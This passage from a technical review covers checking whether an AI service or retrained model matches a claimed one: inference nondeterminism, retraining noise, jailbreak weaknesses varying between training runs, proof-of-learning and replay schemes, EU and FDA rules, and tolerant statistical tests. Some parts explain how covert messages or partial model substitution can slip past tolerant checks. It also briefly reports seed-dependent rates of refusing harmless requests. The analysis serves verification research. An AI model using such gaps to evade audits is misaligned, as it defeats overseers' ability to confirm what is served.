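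How much the differences matter depends on the user. Yuan and colleagues found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied across the 12 set-ups with a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on AIME'24, a competition mathematics test. The test has only 30 problems, so this amounts to fewer than three answers. On MATH500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load changed the answer to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent. Someone who compares two models on 30 problems could easily choose the worse one because of such differences, but a customer who asks thousands of questions would hardly notice them.

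These differences matter more to developers who use reinforcement learning. They train a model on its own answers, and often use one program to generate the answers and another to recompute their probabilities. The training method assumes that the two programs agree. Xin and colleagues report that with standard kernels, the second program matched the first exactly on only 1.0 to 47.7 per cent of tokens. In one experiment, training collapsed with standard kernels but remained stable when the two programs matched.

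Cankaya considers a verifier who monitors a rival state's computers under a treaty. A provider could hide a message in its choices among the tokens that a tolerant test accepts. The text may still read well to the user, so the premise about users can be true without giving this verifier a reason to accept the differences.

### What determinism costs

The slowdown from making outputs deterministic has shrunk since the first batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token, while their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and variation enters when the software switches between them as the batch changes, so Detent fixes the few values that control the switching. The best values depend on the traffic, and values tuned for one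 kind of work can make another kind take up to 4.17 times as long.

Other results also suggest that how much determinism slows a system depends on the design. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of 11 required determinism, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56 per cent, because every request had to use the slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the fast kernels but pads batches so that their shape stays constant, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant serving. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its deterministic service adds about 1.8 per cent to the delay, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims minimal overhead for batch-invariant kernels in a large commercial model. The developers all measured their own systems, but together the figures make it hard to argue that determinism must be slow.

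A setting labelled "deterministic" can still produce different results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on two small models. Three of the four configurations matched in every comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, but none did with Google's Gemma3-4B. One vLLM configuration gave identical scores in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, but in only 5 of 384 between writing an answer and reading it back in. A verifier who recomputes finished answers relies on scores matching between writing and reading.

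Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, and used mathematical proofs and tests to show that it gives the same scores however it schedules requests. The guarantee covers one GPU and a fixed choice of hardware, compiler and number format. It does not ensure that the scores are correct, since an engine that always returned zero would also meet it.

Losing hardware choice is therefore a better reason for tolerance than losing speed. Yao and colleagues object that deterministic replay means giving up hardware makers' mature software libraries. Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because providers use different GPUs and their own kernels. Zhang, Ding and colleagues remove one restriction with kernels that add terms in a fixed tree pattern, which gives the same result however many GPUs share a layer.

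Exact integer arithmetic goes further, because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space available. In the November preprint *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) converts a model's weights to integers once and then runs the whole model without floating-point numbers. The model still rounds when it rescales a result, but only at specified points and by a specified rule. A small Qwen model gave identical scores on an Apple and an AMD processor. GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion weights, gave the same answer to the last bit whether it ran on one machine or on three together.

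The portable integer version is a derivative of the published model, so the parties first have to agree that it counts as the claimed one. In one test, its top token matched the ordinary version's at 509 of 512 positions. Karim claims no speed gain, and GLM-4.5-Air took 633.6 seconds in total to produce a seven-token answer on the three machines. The output can also change with the batch, because the method scales each group of numbers by its largest member, and a group can include numbers from other requests. Karim cites another integer system, for a much smaller model, that avoids this problem. His company sells services based on the software, and the draft defers some of the material needed to repeat the results to a later release.

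| Method | What can vary without changing the output | What the parties still have to share |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions (Cankaya) | The physical card, within one GPU model | Weights, software, GPU model, number format, GPU split and batch size |
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | Batch size | Weights, software, GPU model, number format and GPU split |
| Fixed kernel selection (Xin and colleagues) | Other requests and reuse of earlier results | The same as for batch-invariant kernels, plus the values that control selection |
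| Tree-ordered addition (Zhang, Ding and colleagues) | Batch size and GPU split | Weights, software, GPU model and number format |
| Exact integers (Karim) | Processor type, number of threads and number of machines | Integer weights, rounding rules and the batching schedule |

Even with these methods, a verifier cannot demand an exact match from a provider who shares only the weights. The argument for tolerance is therefore much stronger for an outside customer than for parties who can agree on a set-up in advance.

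### Noise and systematic shifts

Even where the argument holds, it justifies accepting honest noise, not every difference of the same size. Suppose a verifier rates a provider's answers and the reference answers on $n$ different prompts and subtracts one rating from the other. The average difference is

$$\bar d = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

where $b$ is a systematic shift and the $e_i$ are deviations that average zero. If the deviations are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average typically has size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Take invented values of 0.5 for $\sigma$ and 0.02 for $b$. With 100 prompts, the remaining noise is about 0.05 and hides the shift. With 10,000 prompts it is about 0.005, and the shift stands out at four times that size.

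The premise that users seldom mind is plausible only for the $e_i$. A customer who sends many requests gains from some of these deviations and loses from others, but a shift towards worse answers lowers average quality however many requests the customer sends. Anthropic's sampling bug caused such a shift. Quantisation can too, because the provider uses the same rounded weights for every request.

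Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary rounding differences average out. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in six set-ups, sampling answers at random in BF16. When they averaged 16 attempts per problem, accuracy varied across the set-ups with a standard deviation of 1.72 points. With 64 attempts, the standard deviation fell to 0.37. In FP32 it was 0.74 with 64 attempts, so much of the remaining variation probably came from random sampling rather than rounding.

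The verifier needs varied prompts to average out rounding error. Under identical conditions, the same prompt produces the same error every time, so repeating it does not help. The measure also has to keep the direction of each difference. A mismatch rate loses the direction because it counts every changed token the same way, whether the change helped or hurt. If an honest provider's tokens differ from the verifier's at 1.5 per cent of positions, a larger sample will estimate that rate more precisely but will not bring it closer to zero.

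## Two training runs of one recipe

A rounding difference during training changes the model's weights, whereas one during serving can change only an answer. Every later training step starts from the changed weights, so a developer who repeats a training run usually gets a different model, even with the same code and data. The differences between such runs are retraining noise.

### Why the weights differ

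Training begins with random weights, the initialisation. The software then works through the data in small batches, in shuffled order, and adjusts the weights after each batch. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write one such step as

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L_t(W_t) + z_t$$

Here $W_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, and $L_t$ is the model's error on the current batch. The gradient $\nabla L_t$ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, so the step moves the weights the opposite way, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. The last term, $z_t$, is numerical noise from the hardware and its basic software. Fixing the training seed normally fixes the initialisation and the data order, but not $z_t$.

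An example with a single weight $w$ shows how a tiny difference can grow. Suppose the error is $(w^2-1)^2/4$, which is zero at both $w = 1$ and $w = -1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step replaces $w$ with $1.1w - 0.1w^3$. One run starts at 0.001 and another at −0.001. The cubic term is negligible near zero, so each step at first moves both weights about 10 per cent further from zero. After 50 steps the weights are about 0.12 and −0.12. After 100 steps they are very close to 1 and −1, so both runs have almost eliminated the error but have opposite weights.

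Jia and colleagues measured this growth in ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They repeated all 78,000 training steps from the same starting weights and with the same data order, so the two runs differed only through hardware and software noise. The final weights were 97.4 per cent as far apart as those of two models trained from different starting weights with different data orders, so the runs ended nearly unrelated in their weights. When the researchers repeated only one step at a time, the distance was 0.1 per cent of that reference distance.

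The recipe still fixes the architecture, the data and the amount of training, and runs that differ only in their seed tend to reach nearly the same overall accuracy. The distance between their weights also exaggerates how much they differ, as it does for a copy with reordered neurons. Researchers have to compare the runs' outputs to measure the difference.

### How far apart the predictions end up

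Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that separately trained models give to the next token. For each position in a text they computed the KL divergence between two models that differed only in their seed, and then averaged over pairs of models and over positions. They used five runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and 4,662 tokens of English text. The difference between runs went through four phases:

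| Phase | Training steps | What the models are learning | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to about 16 | Almost nothing; all tokens are about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | How common each token is, regardless of context | Falls steeply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding words | Rises steeply |
| Slow reconvergence | From about 2,000 | Finer use of context | Falls slowly in larger models, hardly at all in the smallest |

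The models' predictions of real text improved throughout, including the phase in which the runs moved apart. In an invented example of how this can happen, two models choose among four words, the first of which is always correct. At the start, both give each word 25 per cent. Later, one gives them 60, 30, 5 and 5 per cent, and the other 60, 5, 30 and 5. Both have improved equally at predicting the correct word, but the KL divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.45 because they divide the remaining 40 per cent differently among the wrong words.

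After the third phase, runs of larger models converged again faster, while runs of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began. Runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than at initialisation. Ordinary text contains many common words, so an average over it will tend to understate how much two runs differ on the rarer words that often carry the content of an answer.

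Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern on a grammar test. Their largest model was tiny by current standards, so the trend towards better agreement in larger models may or may not continue at a thousand times the size.

### Which requests a model refuses

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

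Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, asked whether a second pretraining run would leave a model with the same weak points. They took three pretraining runs of each of 25 openly published data recipes and gave every base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. This made 150 models of a billion weights each. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automated judge recorded how often it failed to refuse. They then correlated these failure rates for pairs of models across the prompts, correcting for the randomness of taking only 20 samples. Two models with identical failure rates would score 1.

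| What the two models share | Correlation | Share of one model's reliable failures that the other also has |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A reliable failure is a prompt that the model complied with at least nine times in ten. Repeating the safety training made little difference to the correlation. Repeating the pretraining lowered it by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

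Even 0.811 overstates the agreement between runs, because some prompts are hard for most models and others are easy for nearly all of them. Chang and colleagues could estimate and remove the effect of this shared difficulty on 1,212 prompts. The gap in agreement between pairs that shared a pretraining run and pairs that shared only a recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

They also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, starting from bit-identical weights. Models from these reruns and the original correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. Fixing the seed raised the correlation by only 0.03, which fits what Jia and colleagues saw in an image classifier five years earlier.

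The overall failure rate depended more on the recipe. Data accounted for about 49 per cent of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the post-training seed for 19 per cent, though these shares have wide uncertainty. One model per recipe was still a poor guide, because ranking two recipes by a single model from each gave the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4 per cent of comparisons.

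The study's main weakness is its judge, which often missed refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8 per cent, and an audit lowered the estimate to about 27.8 per cent. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses by hand without knowing which model had written them, and still found a clear gap between pairs that shared a run and pairs that did not. The gap was somewhat smaller in models with a billion weights than in those with 150 or 300 million, and nobody has measured it in a model of commercial size.

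### What varies when only fine-tuning is repeated

Pretraining costs so much that most developers repeat only the later stages. Their results vary as well, but in other properties. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight Alibaba model to reason in Greek. They ran one configuration three times and changed only the seed:

| Seed | Accuracy | Score on the logic questions | Answers without the requested final line |
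|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% |

All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. The length is better evidence of stability, because the share of Greek was already at its maximum and could not rise.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks comparing training corpora before they trained one recipe with three different seeds. The scores differed by up to 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs, so they withdrew five conclusions. They estimated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each variant. Three runs only roughly measure the spread, and two of these three agreed closely, so the noise may come from an occasional bad run rather than an even scatter.

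Safety scores also vary with the fine-tuning seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five models per setting that differed only in seed. In the most extreme case, the score for harmful behaviour was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds and found that the rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 0.023, but the rate of refusing harmless requests differed by up to 0.080.

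However, the direction of an effect often stays the same between runs. In the 2025 study, fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, whatever the seed. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a method for making refusals more robust, reports that its main conclusions held across three training seeds. A claim such as "this method makes models refuse more attacks" is therefore more likely to hold in another run than an exact score, and an exact score is more likely to hold than a list of the prompts that work.

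### From proof-of-learning to exact replay

Retraining noise makes it hard for a verifier to check that a developer carried out a declared training run. If the verifier repeats the whole run, the resulting weights will be far from the developer's even when the developer is honest.

Jia and colleagues avoided this with a scheme called proof-of-learning. During training, the developer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps and records which data went into each step, together with hashes of the data and the training settings. The verifier first checks that the initial weights look random or come with a valid record of their own. It then picks the intervals between checkpoints in which the weights changed most, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the $k$ steps and measures the distance to the developer's next checkpoint. Because every replay starts from one of the developer's checkpoints,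 noise can grow for only $k$ steps.

The scheme accepts an interval if the distance is at most a threshold $\delta$. The threshold must be larger than the largest error of an honest replay but well below the distance between two independently trained models. In the image classifiers that Jia and colleagues tested, the gap between these two values was wide enough to set such a threshold when one checkpoint was saved per pass through the data, which many developers do anyway. Later work found the threshold loose enough for invalid records to pass.

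Researchers have since tried to remove the noise instead of tolerating it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a library called RepOps that performs additions in the same order on different hardware, so that honest runs match bit for bit. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If the results differ, a referee compares hashes to find the first training step at which the providers diverged, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The client gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest. RepOps added about 60 per cent to the training time of a Llama model with a billion weights, and the client also has to pay at least two providers.

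*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model trained from start to finish with RepOps. Its developers published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia card or an Apple chip. The core matrix operations ran several times slower than the standard ones. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replay of all 2,100 fine-tuning steps tested on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In the two smaller models, reproducible arithmetic changed next-token accuracy by at most 0.011 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

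With fully reproducible arithmetic, a second training run with the same seed and data order gives the same weights, so the retrained model is a copy of the original. The recipe has to specify the seed, the data order and the arithmetic, including the order of every addition, and most published recipes do not. In 2021, Jia and colleagues could not reproduce a model exactly using the deterministic settings of a standard library. A complete rerun of their smaller classifier still ended 58 per cent as far from the original as an independently trained model.

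Liu and Sharma concentrate on making the check cheap. Their software multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix after every update and records a hash of the much smaller result, which makes it hard to swap in other weights between steps. It also replays a random sample of updates, 1 per cent in the experiments. If replay were the only safeguard, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ invalid updates would be

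$$1 - 0.99^k$$

The chance of detection is 1 per cent for a single invalid update and 95 per cent for 300. The system detected nearly all changes to the training data that were large enough to matter by published estimates, and training took at most 1.19 times as long. The largest model had 2 billion weights. The fast version's guarantee holds only if the developer cannot tamper with a protected program running on the developer's own machine.

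Tolerant checks are still used because exact replay limits the choice of software and often reduces speed. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, compare gradients instead of weights, because later parts of an update can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They first run the declared training honestly on different GPUs, record how far the gradients differ, and use the whole spread of these differences as the limit. With fixed training settings, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest cases. When they reused a limit for other data, input lengths or GPUs, it wrongly rejected at most 1.1 per cent. The check added 14.3 per cent to the computation and caught every dishonest run they tried. They claim protection only against deviations that appear in the gradients, and their scheme needs an honest majority among the auditors.

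A verifier can check a cryptographic proof of training without rerunning the training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every update from proofs that certify a property of the training or its result. The first kind establishes how the weights were produced, but Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs in 2025 took at least 10,000 times the resources of the computation itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses the less demanding second kind to prove that a particular, undisclosed set of weights reaches a claimed value on stated evaluation texts. A model retrained from the same recipe could get a similar certificate for its own weights, because the proof covers the finished model's performance and not how it was trained.

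### When old test results cover a new model

A developer who retrains or updates a model would rather not repeat every test. The European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models and the United States' rules for medical devices both address this directly.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the chapter appeared, or have gone through the chapter's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The comparison applies to one type of risk at a time, and the new model has to meet three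 conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
2. On relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are no higher than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
3. There are no known differences in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, uses or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

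Among other exemptions, a model that qualifies does not need evaluation by independent outside experts for that risk. The benchmarks in the second condition measure dangerous capability, so a lower score counts as safer, and a model can score any amount below the reference.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law at the end of 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan together with the device. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan contains a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining procedure, the tests and the criteria for passing. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release a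 retrained version without a new application if it followed the protocol, the version met the criteria and the device keeps its intended use. The accepted difference therefore depends on the criteria in each device's plan.

The FDA's approach carries over the permission to sell the device but not the test results, because each new version must pass its own tests. The EU's provision lets a short set of benchmarks replace part of a longer evaluation, so it relies more on the new model resembling the old one in ways the benchmarks do not measure.

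US law also guards against the drift that a series of small permitted changes can cause. Another manufacturer that wants to show its product is equivalent to an existing device must compare the product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one later modified under a plan.

### Whether a retrained twin should count

The scientific argument for accepting a twin is that a claim about a training method has to hold when the training is repeated. If a safety method works in one run and fails in the next, the first result is weak evidence about the method. A researcher who reruns the recipe and gets similar averages has confirmed the claim, and it would be unreasonable to reject the replication because the weights differ. To test such a claim, the researcher needs to measure retraining noise as well.

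Developers also have a practical argument for accepting the twin. They retrain models to correct faults and add recent data. If every run required the full set of tests, they would have a reason to delay corrections. The rules already accept versions that differ much more from the original than a twin does, so it would be odd to exclude the twin.

The objection is that people often use test results to make claims about a particular set of weights. Suppose experts search a model for weaknesses, and the developer then monitors or blocks the prompts they found. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, about 39 per cent of one model's reliable failures were not reliable failures in a model from another run of the same recipe. The same holds in reverse, so the old list would miss a similar share of the new model's reliable failures. Two models can differ in this way even if their averages are equal.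 Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, meaning a deliberate search for such failures.

The EU conditions could reject or accept a twin for the wrong reason. Suppose its score on each benchmark is equally likely to fall slightly above or below the original's. With five independent benchmarks and no margin, it would have only a 1 in 32 chance of scoring at or below the original on all of them. The Code's margin and its exception for small gains prevent this, but the Code gives no figure for either, and a margin wide enough to accept twins has to reflect how much scores vary between runs. Benchmark scores within the margin don't show which requests the twin refuses. The third condition might cover differences in refusals, but only if they are known and could foreseeably increase the risk. A developer now has reason to expect that a model from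 a new pretraining run will fail on different prompts, without knowing whether it will be more dangerous overall.

The objection is much weaker when the developer keeps the base model and repeats only the safety training. Chang and colleagues found that each prompt's failure rate then barely changed, so the old list of weaknesses remains a good starting point. Other results may still not carry over. For example, the accuracy of the fine-tuned Greek models fell by more than seven points with one of three seeds. Whether a result applies to the new model therefore depends on which stage the developer repeated and how much that result varies between runs.

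Measuring how much a recipe's results vary takes several runs. This is practical for fine-tuning, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed only one extra run to discover that their comparisons were unreliable. Pretraining takes far more compute. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of 7 billion weights, each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours. A developer of a far larger model will rarely have a second pretraining run to compare. Without one, the developer cannot know how much of a safety result comes from the recipe and how much from that particular run, so the case for testing the new weights directly is stronger.

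## How a tolerance is set and what it costs

A test without tolerance starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the provider and the reference give every answer with exactly the same probability. It rejects the provider when the answers would be too unlikely if that hypothesis were true. Honest providers seldom satisfy the hypothesis, because hardware and serving settings shift the probabilities slightly.

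Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference answers "yes" to a question half the time. The verifier asks a provider the question repeatedly and rejects the provider if its share of "yes" answers exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that a provider with a true share of 50 per cent would be rejected 5 per cent of the time. One honest provider uses a permitted setting that raises its true share to 50.5 per cent, and a substitute has a true share of 55 per cent.

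| Answers collected | Threshold | Honest provider (50.5%) rejected | Substitute (55%) rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | about 6% of the time | about 25% |
| 620 | 53.3% | 8% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 50.8% | 26% | practically always |
| 100,000 | 50.3% | 94% | practically always |

The test works tolerably with 620 answers and badly with 100,000, because more data let it detect a difference that nobody cares about. Given enough answers, it will reject an honest provider for any deviation, however small. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had the same problem. With over 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter would have counted as a difference.

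With only 100 answers, the substitute passes about three times in four, so a pass is weak evidence that two models are equal. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call treating a non-significant result as evidence of equality one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. A test may find no significant difference because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one. A verifier who wanted to approve a provider could make a pass more likely by asking very few questions.

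### Reversing the burden of proof

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the two services differ by at least a stated margin. The provider passes only if the data rule this out. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. One test must show that the true difference is below the upper margin, and the other that it is above the lower margin.

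In the yes-or-no example, the margin is 5 percentage points. The verifier forms an interval by adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the measured share of "yes", and passes the provider if the whole interval lies between 45 and 55 per cent. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, here $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ answers. With 100 answers it is 5 points, so the interval is over 16 points wide and even a provider that scores exactly 50 per cent fails. With about 860 answers, a provider whose true share is 50 per cent passes 80 per cent of the time, and one whose true share is 55 per cent passes 5 per cent of the time.

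The 5 per cent limit now applies to misses instead of false alarms, and a lack of data counts against the provider instead of in its favour. This suits a regulator deciding whether an updated model may rely on its predecessor's approval, but not a customer who wants to accuse a provider of cheating, because having too few answers isn't evidence of fraud.

A finding of equivalence is hard to interpret without knowing the margin used. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether models score equally well in both languages, with a margin of 10 points either way. Twelve models passed, but a more sensitive comparison found that four of them scored differently in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points. The two results are compatible, but a model with a measured gap of 4.8 points could not have passed with a margin of 3.

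The verifier can also report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does, and let readers decide whether it is small enough. If 10,000 answers contain 50.4 per cent "yes", the deviation from 50 per cent is 0.4 points and the standard error is 0.5, so the smallest margin is 0.4 + 1.645 × 0.5, or about 1.2 points. A reader can rely on this result if they can accept a difference of 2 points, but not if they can accept only 1.

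### A test with two limits

An ordinary test limits false alarms, and an equivalence test limits misses. To control both, the verifier needs two thresholds for the true difference. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines a tolerant test as one that, with high probability, accepts whenever the difference is at most $\varepsilon_1$ and rejects whenever it is at least $\varepsilon_2$. There is no guarantee for differences in between.

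The gap between the limits determines how many answers the verifier needs. For a yes-or-no question with a share near 50 per cent, the number is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\times 0.5}{\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1}\right)^2$$

Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard errors that correspond to 5 per cent false alarms and 80 per cent power, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single answer. If the verifier has to catch a substitute at 55 per cent, the cost rises as follows:

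| Highest "yes" share the test must accept | Gap to the substitute | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no tolerance) | 5 points | 620 |
| 51% | 4 points | 970 |
| 52% | 3 points | 1,720 |
| 53% | 2 points | 3,860 |
| 54% | 1 point | 15,460 |

A tolerance of 2 points nearly triples the number of answers needed, and a tolerance of 4 points multiplies it by 25. If the two limits were equal, no finite number of answers would be enough.

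With 1,720 answers, the threshold for the measured share is 54.0 per cent. It is above 52 per cent because the measured share of an honest provider at the limit can exceed 52 per cent by chance. As the sample grows, the verifier can lower the threshold towards 52 per cent, so $\varepsilon_1$ is the tolerance that remains without sampling error. A provider with a true share of 53 per cent is between the limits, and the test rejects it about one time in five.

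*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a single limit $\varepsilon$ and lets the number of answers vary. The test compares scores, such as the toxicity of each answer, between an original model and its current version. It works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the two are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. The stake starts at 1. A small neural network trained on earlier answers places each bet, and the stake grows if the network distinguishes the two models' scores. To allow for the tolerance, the test also divides the stake by $e^{\varepsilon}$ after every pair of answers. The verifier rejects the hypothesis when the stake reaches 20. If the true difference is within $\varepsilon$, the probability of rejection is at most 5 per cent, however long the test runs.

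The division is repeated with each pair of answers, and a larger tolerance divides the stake by more each time. At $\varepsilon = 0.0038$, the stake shrinks by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 pairs. At $\varepsilon = 0.076$, it shrinks by the same factor over only 50 pairs. Richter and colleagues tried a range of tolerances on five fine-tuned versions of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using 4,000 samples per run. At the lowest tolerances, they detected all five versions every time. They detected a version less often as the tolerance approached that version's true distance from the original, and almost never when the tolerance exceeded it.

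### Why tolerance costs more when there are many possible answers

A yes-or-no question has two outcomes, but a verifier may want to compare the probabilities of thousands. Canonne and colleagues worked out how the cost grows with the number of possible outcomes, written here as $k$. If the verifier knows the reference distribution exactly, the number of answers needed is

$$\tilde{\Theta}\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{k}{\log k}\,\max(\rho,\,\rho^2)\right), \qquad \text{where } \rho = \varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2^2$$

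The symbol $\tilde{\Theta}$ means that the formula gives the rate of growth, leaving out constant factors and one logarithmic factor. Each distance is the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. Without tolerance, $\varepsilon_1$ is zero, the second term disappears, and the number of samples needed grows with $\sqrt{k}$. If $\varepsilon_1$ is a substantial part of $\varepsilon_2$, such as half, the second term is the larger one and the number of samples grows almost in proportion to $k$.

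| Possible outcomes | Exact test, $\sqrt{k}$ | Substantial tolerance, $k/\log k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 72,000 |

These figures show only how the two costs grow. The actual numbers of answers also depend on the limits and the missing constants.

The exact test can work with so few samples because the verifier can count repeated answers. Suppose the reference gives each of a million answers with equal probability. Two random answers then match with probability one in a million, and any other distribution over those answers produces more repeats on average. A sample of a few thousand answers contains millions of pairs, enough to detect an excess of repeats.

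But repeats are a poor guide to how large a difference is. Suppose one provider gives a particular answer an extra 1 per cent of the time and otherwise matches the reference. Its total variation distance from the reference is 0.01, but repeats become about 100 times as common. Another provider never gives half of the possible answers and gives each of the others twice as often. Its distance is 0.5, but repeats only double. A tolerant test has to accept the first provider and reject the second, but ranking them by repeats would put them in the wrong order. The verifier needs much more information about the probabilities of individual answers, which takes almost as many samples as there are possible answers.

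A small enough tolerance doesn't change how fast the required number of samples grows with the number of outcomes, $k$. Canonne and colleagues put the limit at $1/\sqrt{k}$ or $\varepsilon_2/\sqrt[4]{k}$, whichever is smaller, so with a million outcomes it is at most 0.001. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing*, prove that for any property that does not depend on how the outcomes are labelled, such as being uniform, tolerance at most squares the number of samples, apart from logarithmic factors.

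The verifier needs more answers if the reference is also a service that returns only samples. Even an exact test then needs on the order of $k^{2/3}$ answers when $\varepsilon_2$ is fixed, which for a million outcomes is about 10,000 rather than 1,000.

None of this applies directly to long texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different texts of ten tokens, and the square root of that is still $10^{25}$. The formula describes the hardest reference distribution, and Canonne and colleagues also prove a version in which very rare outcomes hardly count. This helps when a model nearly always gives one of a few answers, but not when almost every answer to an open question is new. The formula also assumes that all answers come from one distribution, but each prompt has its own, so a verifier who sends 1,000 different prompts gets only one sample from each of 1,000 distributions.

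Verifiers therefore reduce each text to something with few possible values. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask services for random digits or short random strings, because open-ended text has too many outcomes to audit directly. Reducing a text can hide a difference between models but never enlarge one. If two models both answer "yes" half of the time but give explanations of very different quality, a test that records only the first word will find no distance between them. The tolerance then limits only differences in the first word, so the explanations can differ by any amount.

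### How much substitution a tolerance allows

A provider that diverts a random fraction $r$ of requests to a substitute serves a mixture, like the router among the hard cases. If the substitute lies at total variation distance $d$ from the claimed model, the mixture lies at distance $r\,d$, because mixing multiplies every difference in probability by $r$. A test with tolerance $\varepsilon_1$ therefore has to accept the provider whenever

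$$r \le \frac{\varepsilon_1}{d}$$

With a tolerance of 0.02 and a substitute at distance 0.4 from the reference, the provider can send 5 per cent of its traffic to the substitute, because the resulting mixture is 0.02 from the reference. Testing more requests doesn't reduce this share. It only gives a more precise estimate of a distance the verifier has agreed to accept.

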